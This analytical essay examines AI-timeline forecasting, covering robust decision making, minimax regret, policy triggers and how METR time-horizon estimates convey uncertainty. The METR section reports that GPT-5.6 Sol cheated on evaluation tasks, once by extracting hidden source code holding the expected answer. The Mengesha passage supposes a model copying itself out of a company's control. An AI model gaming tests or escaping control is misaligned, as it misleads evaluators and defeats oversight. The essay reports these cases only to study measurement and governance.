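The governance writer argues that even rough evidence can matter a great deal when the best plans for early and late AGI are very different and no compromise does well in either case. The writer compares this to a corner solution in economics, where the best choice is to put everything into one option. An invented example gives the payoffs of two careers in AI policy.

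| | AGI within a few years | AGI in several decades |
|---|---|---|
| Work on urgent policy now | 10 | 2 |
| Build up expertise first | 1 | 8 |

If p is the probability of AGI within a few years, working on urgent policy has the higher expected payoff when p is above 40%. Its advantage is

15 × (p − 0.4)

As the writer claims, a forecast that raises someone's probability from 38% to 42% therefore reverses their plan. But it improves their expected payoff by only 0.3, because the two plans are almost equally good at 42%. A forecast that rightly moved them from 30% to 70% would also reverse the plan, but it would improve their expected payoff by 4.5.

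The writer is right that the stakes are higher when the plans diverge sharply. If all the payoffs differed by a fifth as much, every gain in this example would be a fifth as large, but so would every potential loss. If an overconfident model convinces someone that the chance is 70% when the evidence supports 20%, they give up the better plan and lose 3 in expected payoff. So the divergence is a reason to look for evidence, including rough evidence, but not to give that evidence more weight than its reliability supports.

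The claim is also stronger for one person than for a whole field, because one person can hardly pursue both careers at once, while a funder can support people in each. The writer thinks that neither kind of work yet has enough people for returns to fall much as more join, which would favour putting all new resources into whichever plan looks better. But if the first few experts in a legislature achieve most of what is possible there, it is best to divide people between the two plans, and a modest change in the probability of early AGI should then move only a few of them.

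## Plans that depend less on the forecast

titotal ended his critique of the AI 2027 model by advising readers to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty in how AI actually goes", and to avoid actions that could backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong. Lifland mostly agreed as far as timelines go. With some exceptions, he doesn't think people should do things that would go badly wrong if AGI came late. But, as mentioned earlier, he thinks that even robust planning needs some idea of the odds. titotal didn't explain how to find robust plans. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND have worked on that problem since the 1990s, mainly for subjects such as water supply and climate policy.

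### Testing plans instead of predicting

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. AI timelines are uncertain in all three ways. Forecasters disagree about whether to extrapolate task lengths or computing power, they give early AGI very different probabilities, and people who accept the same date still disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

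In 1982, RAND had a dispute similar to the one over AI 2027. Argentina had occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force was on its two-month voyage to the South Atlantic. Analysts who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces each side had. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions. Lempert later answered that such a model could still have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them.

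Lempert's method, Robust Decision Making, starts with candidate plans, whereas people normally agree on the probabilities first and then look for the plan that is best on average. Lempert and colleagues use a computer to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common, revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. The revision often consists of a signpost (something to watch for) and an action to take if it appears.

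*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for cleaner technology to a carbon tax. They used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures, all of which fitted the historical data. Mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so the model was useless for predicting emissions, but it was still useful for comparing policies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The tax and subsidies together did best in most other cases, and were only slightly worse when they did not do best. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this result, and found none.

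People who disagreed about climate damage could therefore support the same policy, unless they were fairly sure the problems were minor. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes this kind of analysis can repair strained relations between policy experts, decision-makers and the public.

### Minimax regret

One rule for choosing between plans without probabilities is minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future:

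regret(a, s) = K(a, s) − min_b K(b, s)

Here K(a, s) is the cost of plan a in future s, and the minimum is over all available plans b. The planner finds each plan's largest possible regret and chooses the plan with the smallest one.

Suppose a government is preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. Such AI may arrive early, say within five years, or late. The government can prepare fully now, prepare in stages and speed up if AI advances quickly, or wait. The costs below are invented and include preparation and any harm from the AI.

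| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged preparation | 18 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret, although it is never the best plan in hindsight. A government that cared only about limiting the worst possible cost would prepare fully, because full preparation never costs more than 10.

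The same plan is best over a wide range of probabilities. If the probability of early arrival is p, the expected cost is 10 for full preparation, 4 + 14p for staged preparation and 100p for waiting. Staged preparation is the cheapest when p is between 4/86 and 6/14, or about 5% and 43%. Two forecasters who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 40% should therefore both recommend staged preparation, and the government does not need to settle which of them is right.

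### Why some forecast is still necessary

Lifland's objection applies outside that range. The government should wait if the probability is 2% and prepare fully if it is 60%. But choosing staged preparation by mistake would add only about 2.3 to its expected cost at 2%, and about 2.4 at 60%. Waiting by mistake at 20% would add 13.2, since waiting has an expected cost of 20 and staged preparation has one of 6.8.

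The result also depends on the costs, which may be as hard to estimate as the probabilities. Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret only if it costs less than 20 when AI arrives early. Considering a plan can also change the result, even if the government rejects it. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that would cost 4 if AI arrives early and 30 if it arrives late. Its maximum regret is 30, so the government rejects it. But it lowers the best achievable cost of early arrival from 10 to 4, which raises the maximum regret of staged preparation to 14 and leaves that of full preparation at 10. A government that followed the rule would therefore switch to full preparation.

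Lempert and colleagues often use a looser rule, under which a good plan performs acceptably across a wide range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that anyone can say what a wide range is without bringing probabilities back in. An older rule from Martin Starr inspired this one. Starr recommended the plan that is best for the largest share of possible probabilities. In the example, full preparation is best for 57% of the possible values of p, staged preparation for 38% and waiting for 5%, so Starr would recommend full preparation. But his method counts a 90% chance of early arrival as no less credible than a 10% chance. Anyone who believed that would in effect be giving early arrival a probability of 50%, and Lempert and colleagues want to avoid single probabilities of this kind.

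Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that, if the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, the values in the range are not rival candidates for the true one, and the share that favours a plan is not itself a probability. They aren't sure how convincing this is, and they think it fails when planners count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that the method can't yet be recommended on its track record, because it is new and the policies in question take decades to play out.

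So Lifland is right that a planner needs some forecast, but in this example the forecast only has to show whether the chance of early arrival is between 5% and 43%. A forecast with serious faults may be able to do that.

### How RAND sorts AI policies

Sarma and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI policy without calculation. They separate policies worth pursuing on any timeline from those that make sense only on some, and they time others according to what people can observe.

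| Kind of policy | What should determine its timing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Nothing, so begin now | Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, forums for international coordination |
| Useful on some timelines | An openly stated timeline, with regular reassessment | Strict safety requirements soon (if AGI is near), waiting to see how jobs change (if it is far off) |
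| Security and safety | What AI can demonstrably do, even before release | Stronger safeguards once a model can help design dangerous pathogens |
| Research and competitiveness | Nothing, so continue steadily | Research programmes, training, computing infrastructure |
| Economic adjustment | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Retraining, better unemployment insurance |

The first row is the most convincing because the ability to test AI systems stays useful even if AGI comes late or from a technology that nobody has thought of yet. For such policies, Sarma and colleagues are right that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence".

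That difference matters more for economic adjustment. Governments can wait for job losses before paying out more unemployment insurance, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the legislation, funding and administration take years to put in place. A government therefore has to build these systems before it sees the job losses that would justify using them, and three years could be most of the time it has. Retraining might not help if AI replaced workers in many occupations at once, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

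Sarma and colleagues' advice to support AI research doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but it assumes that keeping the United States ahead is a goal. Someone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely would object to spending on that research, and more strongly the sooner they expected AGI.

### Triggers for reassessment

Staged preparation works only if someone notices in time that AI is advancing quickly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what would trigger a reassessment. Their two examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any scenario in which AGI is still far away.

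Both triggers would be hard to observe. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, five times the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. AI companies are in the best position to measure how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for using Lempert's methods in AI governance, warns that where everyone has a reason to keep progress secret, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act.

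Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to make officials look at their assumptions again, without automatically setting off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. They think that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people will argue about what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

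A duty to reconsider avoids committing a government to a bad response, but it is easy to ignore. Officials who did nothing after earlier milestones may hold a meeting after the next one and still not act.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, prefers firmer commitments. AI companies already tie some safeguards to the results of capability tests, but Mengesha objects that these triggers are internal and cover each hazard separately. A cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems might fall between two categories, as might a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further.

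Mengesha therefore proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority running the register could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they failed to act.

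The main attraction of the idea is that the participants wouldn't have to agree on the probability of any scenario. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to invest together to prevent a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the danger threshold was, and Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubt about what the others would do. A register could reduce that doubt, although the threshold would remain unknown.

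Bonds make badly chosen triggers more expensive. Mengesha acknowledges that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while an insensitive trigger lets harm build up unnoticed. Companies also prefer vague commitments, which help them negotiate with regulators and competitors. A reasonable compromise would be to commit firmly to cheap, reversible steps, such as notifying other participants and running further tests, and to leave expensive ones to judgement.

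### First applications to AI

The register is only a proposal, as is most recent work applying these ideas to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the means to act early and expand their response, and that they adjust regulation quickly as conditions change. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that national AI strategy should centre on resilience and risk management.

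The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, because the writer has to explain who does what and meets difficulties that an abstract argument leaves out. The test is useful even to readers who reject the group's timelines. But a single scenario covers only one future, and its author may choose one in which the policy happens to work. Lempert's method includes a deliberate search for futures in which the policy fails.

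Perhaps nobody has yet done such a search for AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, whose author had not seen any computational work of this kind in the field, proposes a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures. These might combine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with various outcomes for the island's chip factories, preparations by the US government and degrees of Dutch cooperation on export controls. The paper also warns that research groups that now make different mistakes might all start to make the same ones if they share a model.

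### When no robust plan is available

Robust planning is much harder if, as the AI governance writer argued, no compromise between planning for early AGI and planning for late AGI does well. In the earlier example, urgent policy work had payoffs of 10 if AGI came early and 2 if it came late, and building up expertise first had payoffs of 1 and 8. Suppose a mixed career has payoffs of 3 and 4. The maximum regret is 6 for urgent work, 9 for building expertise and 7 for the mixture, so urgent work is the most robust of the three.

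Minimax regret favours urgent work here regardless of the forecast. If the chance of early AGI were only 5%, that would be a poor choice, with an expected payoff of 2.4 instead of 7.65. A cautious decision rule therefore can't replace a forecast when the available plans differ this much. But if the mixed career had payoffs of 6 and 5, its maximum regret would be only 4. Whether a good compromise exists depends on the particular careers and policies, and the writer gives reasons to doubt it but no estimates.

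Staged preparation has a different weakness, because the later stages take time. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the measures they recommend may not be ready in time if the leaders of some AI companies are right to expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put the quickest measures first.

Suppose the government in the example speeds up too late, so that staged preparation costs 60 instead of 18 if AI arrives early. The maximum regret of staged preparation rises from 8 to 50, and full preparation becomes the better choice under minimax regret. Staged preparation now has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of early arrival is between about 9% and 11%, so choosing it on that basis requires a very precise forecast, when before it seemed to require hardly any. Before relying on later stages, a government should therefore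 compare how long they take with how much warning its triggers are likely to give. Sarma and colleagues think that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI is possible in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators continuously.

### Spending less effort on timelines

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI models, thinks that timelines get far more attention than they deserve. On this view, someone whose plans change with every new forecast has a fragile plan and should look for a better one. The leader has seen people give up projects that would have been most productive around 2029, then spend months looking for something faster but worse. These people seemed to think that work counts only if they finish it before the median forecast date for AGI.

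A simple calculation supports this complaint. Suppose a project produces benefits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four years, and the chances that AGI has not arrived by then are 90%, 75%, 60% and 50%. If benefits count only before AGI, the project's expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.2

Someone who spends the first year looking for a faster project and then produces 2 a year can expect only 3.7. Even if the four chances were 50%, 20%, 5% and 0%, continuing would be worth about twice as much as switching, so this person could safely ignore most news about timelines.

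However, the campaigner's plan also depends on a forecast. The campaigner supports a pause because they think the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years. A pause may well make sense whether AGI is two years away or ten, but someone who expected no dangerous AI before 2070 would see major drawbacks and little benefit in a pause now.

One commenter agreed that people plan too much around the median, but replied that evidence-based forecasts had made governments and others take AGI seriously when they would otherwise have focused on other problems. The campaigner thought forecasts mostly cause panic and quibbling over details. Both effects are plausible, but neither person offered evidence of which is more common.

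Sarma and colleagues still want more investment in forecasting, mainly to learn what to watch and when to reconsider a plan. This can be consistent with arguing less about dates, as the government in the first example shows. If it puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, a debate that raises its estimate to 25% doesn't help it, because it would prepare in stages either way. But if it could find out for certain whether AI would arrive early or late, it would prepare fully if early and wait if late, cutting its expected cost from 6.8 to 2. No measurement will provide such certainty, but one that gave a few years' reliable warning could achieve a good part of that reduction.

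## How to state the uncertainty

The government in the earlier example only needed to know whether the chance of early transformative AI was between 5% and 43%, but it couldn't work out even that from a single date. A forecaster should give a probability distribution and state exactly what event it covers, the date of the forecast and the conditions it assumes. The forecaster should also list which sources of uncertainty the distribution includes and which it omits, and explain what evidence would change it. METR and AI 2027 have both left out some of this information, and readers have often made wrong assumptions about what was missing.

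### The target and how people misread it

According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into the time-horizon graph in several ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, now addresses the most common misreadings. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everybody's job for a day, because most jobs are outside software, are less clearly specified than METR's tasks and require more background knowledge. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

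A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon in length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks it can do may therefore get a success rate well above 50%.

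Journalists have corrected some of these mistakes and made others. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon isn't how long an AI can keep running. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), notes that the graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. But it also says the graph shows the length of task that AI can complete "reliably", when AI succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) claims that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when the original figure was about seven.

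METR is partly to blame, because it introduced the measure in 2025 as the length of tasks that AI agents "can complete". Witkin objects that the models complete them only sometimes. The success rate matters because failures do more harm in some uses than in others. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that a system with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is extremely useful to a researcher who checks its work and discards the failures, but not to a company that sends the output straight to customers.

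A forecast about METR's tasks can also be right while a forecast about AI research is wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the 80% horizon on the company's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. But employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would make its progress look slower than it is.

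METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) partly tests the difference. According to Newsroom America, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. Anyone who uses that trend to forecast automated AI research should therefore state that they assume judgement will improve too.

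### The date and the conditions

A forecast's publication date can be misleading. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited an October 2025 journal article for the AI researchers' median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, and described it as coming from the most recent large survey. But the researchers had answered that survey in 2023. Someone who dates the forecast by the article will assume it reflects two more years of AI progress than it does. In the next round, in December 2024, the median was five years earlier.

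Measurements need a date and a version for the same reason. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old intervals. Still, someone who compares an old value for one model with a new value for another may mistake a change in the tasks for a change in AI capability.

Conditions can change a forecast more than either of these. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only half of that, or about 40%. The unconditional median is therefore later, in the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). If the chance of AGI before 2100 were only 45%, there would be no unconditional median this century,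 although the conditional median could still be 2050.

The 40% is approximate because it is the product of two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 20%, 40% and 18%, and the median of those is 20%. Survey organisers can avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

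Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down need a similar correction. Suppose such a forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would reduce the chance of AGI by 2030 to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%.

### What METR's intervals cover

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling its tasks. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. METR then refits the success curve to this sample, records the horizon, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the interval, which shows how much the result depends on the tasks METR happened to include.

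The uncertainty is large for recent models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

The result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows why a headline figure should come with its interval. METR estimated the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so "at least" reflects the limit of the test more than a lower bound on what the model can do. The interval extends down to about half the headline figure. Its ends are 2.7 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at 207 days per doubling.

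The intervals also leave out several sources of doubt. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, estimates how much they matter.

| Source of doubt | Covered by the interval? | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives |
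| Whether to include public tasks | Partly | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 10% for others |
| Noise in the human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |

Fitting a logistic curve can lower a model's time horizon even when its results improve. In a METR analysis, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain the fit.

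These omissions tend to bias the estimate upward. When the author left out the public tasks and corrected for noise in the human times, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 5 hours 20 minutes. That is just inside the published interval, but a reader who sees "12 hours, from 5 to 66" would naturally think the true value is more likely far above 12 than far below it. The correction itself is very uncertain, because it involves adding noise to the data, observing the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise.

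Witkin argues that proper intervals for the human times would be "enormous", and that METR couldn't calculate them because its sample is biased and the same people were timed on several tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) has since tried, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the models' horizons by only 14%. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them.

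Witkin seems to be wrong about random error but right that a resampling interval can't account for bias in the sample. For a forecast based on the trend, it matters more that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It could still change by more if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the longest tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

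Readers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too little from wide intervals. One critic of METR noticed that the intervals for GPT-4 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, and took this to mean that the test can't tell them apart. But all models attempt largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both scores. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of two horizons, measured in doublings, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

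√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two models' time horizons each have a standard error of half a doubling, which gives a 95% interval of about a factor of two either way. If the errors were independent, the 95% margin for the difference between the horizons would be 1.4 doublings. With a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be 0.6 doublings, and a lead of one doubling would exceed it. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show how correlated the errors are. Even so, Thomas Kwa writes in METR's January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

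### Three horizons for one model

An interval is even less informative when the result depends on a choice about scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

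| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 2.6 years of progress at the long-run rate. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval extends to almost six working years. If METR had published only the first row, readers could not have known that the scoring rule mattered more than all the uncertainty included in the interval.

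METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable way to judge a model with an unreliable score, but it means METR's conclusion can't also be used as new evidence that the trend has continued.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the report and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Readers need to know about such arrangements because no statistical interval accounts for results a company might have kept out.

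### The AI 2027 graph

In June 2025, Eli Lifland conceded that a graph the AI 2027 forecasters had publicised did not closely represent a typical run of their model. The graph was supposed to show how the time horizon would grow if superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, but its curve rose faster than a typical run with that arrival date. Someone who compared actual progress with the graph alone would therefore not have been testing the model's forecast.

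Even a correct graph of those runs would have needed a prominent label. Runs in which superhuman coders arrive by March 2027 are faster than the model's median run, so their curve shows an early arrival rather than what the forecasters expected. Lifland also agreed that the name of the model's "exponential" case needed clarifying, because growth in that case still became faster than exponential once AI began to speed up AI research.

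The forecasters showed the uncertainty better in the graph at the top of their write-up, which plotted three separate distributions, two from individual forecasters and one from the forecasting group FutureSearch. All three came from the same model, but their medians ranged from 2027 to 2032, so readers could see at a glance that the date depended heavily on who had chosen the inputs.

### A fuller statement

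In March 2026, a forecaster using METR's trend could have written something like this:

> This forecast, made on 20 March 2026, is for when the first public AI model will reach a 50% time horizon of 160 hours on software tasks like METR's. If horizons double every 207 days from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, this will happen around March 2028. METR's interval for that model's horizon gives dates from October 2026 to December 2028. If horizons instead double every 89 days, the date is January 2027. The probabilities, set by judgement, are 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2029. They assume no deliberate slowdown and make no separate allowance for bias in the human task times. The forecast will change if the best horizon in February 2027 is below 20 hours or above 80.

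The last sentence comes from the trend, which implies about 41 hours by February 2027, with a factor of two allowed on either side. The probabilities don't follow from any formula, and the statement includes that caveat. A reader who disagrees with them can keep the calculated dates and change the weights on the two doubling times.

### Words and numbers

Forecasters often use words instead of numbers because exact probabilities seem too precise. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. Lifland used the same phrase for superhuman coders by the end of 2027, but he also gave a range of roughly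 25% to 40%, so readers knew what odds he meant.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. People's interpretations differed considerably from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions available.

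Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) extended this work to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. People generally took the IPCC's probability terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term in the sentence. A glossary at the front of a report on AI timelines is therefore probably not enough.

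Forecasters who give numerical ranges may lose little trust by doing so. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either with no statement of uncertainty or with one given in words or as a numerical range. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words.

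These results suggest that a numerical range would have reduced trust in the AI 2027 model less than the kind of general disclaimer Lifland was reluctant to add. However, the experiments tested facts about the world, not forecasts of an unprecedented event, and few ranges in the news are as wide as METR's 8.5 to 55 hours. Readers who see that interval might rightly trust METR's estimate less.

Vague words remain common in writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, calls it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Listing these possibilities helps planners decide what to prepare for, but they can't tell from "plausible" whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or a 40% chance, and those figures could justify different plans.

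Giving probabilities also reveals disagreements between people who could all agree that something "might" happen. When the New York Times reporter asked METR's researchers for the probability that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a carefully worded forecast can change the outcome once people act on it. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. In 1994, the Semiconductor Industry Association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmap, which helped manufacturers, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Moore's forecast was useful partly because it influenced what happened.

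METR's graph may be having a similar effect. The New York Times article describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the longest horizon, and investors spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope that the trend continues. It gives no evidence of how much they would have spent without the graph, and they have many other reasons to want better models.

A forecast can also work against itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that early timelines may attract money and talent, which would speed AI up, but may also provoke regulation that slows it down. Late timelines may reduce investment or make governments complacent. Let f be the published probability of AGI by some year, and suppose that the actual probability is

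p = a + b × f

Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the actual probability a + bp, where a is the probability if nobody reacts to the forecast and b measures how strongly people react. If a is 20% and b is 0.3, publishing 20% raises the actual probability to 26%, so the forecast is too low. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is a/(1 − b), or about 29%. If people respond by slowing AI down, so that b is −0.3, the correct forecast is about 15%. Nobody knows b for AI timelines, or even whether it is positive.

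This also complicates scoring. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 60% chance, a government takes precautions that reduce it to 10%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would have got for answering 50%, even though the warning may have been right and useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies. The forecaster could then state a 60% chance without precautions and 10% with them, and only the 10% would be scored, because the government took precautions.
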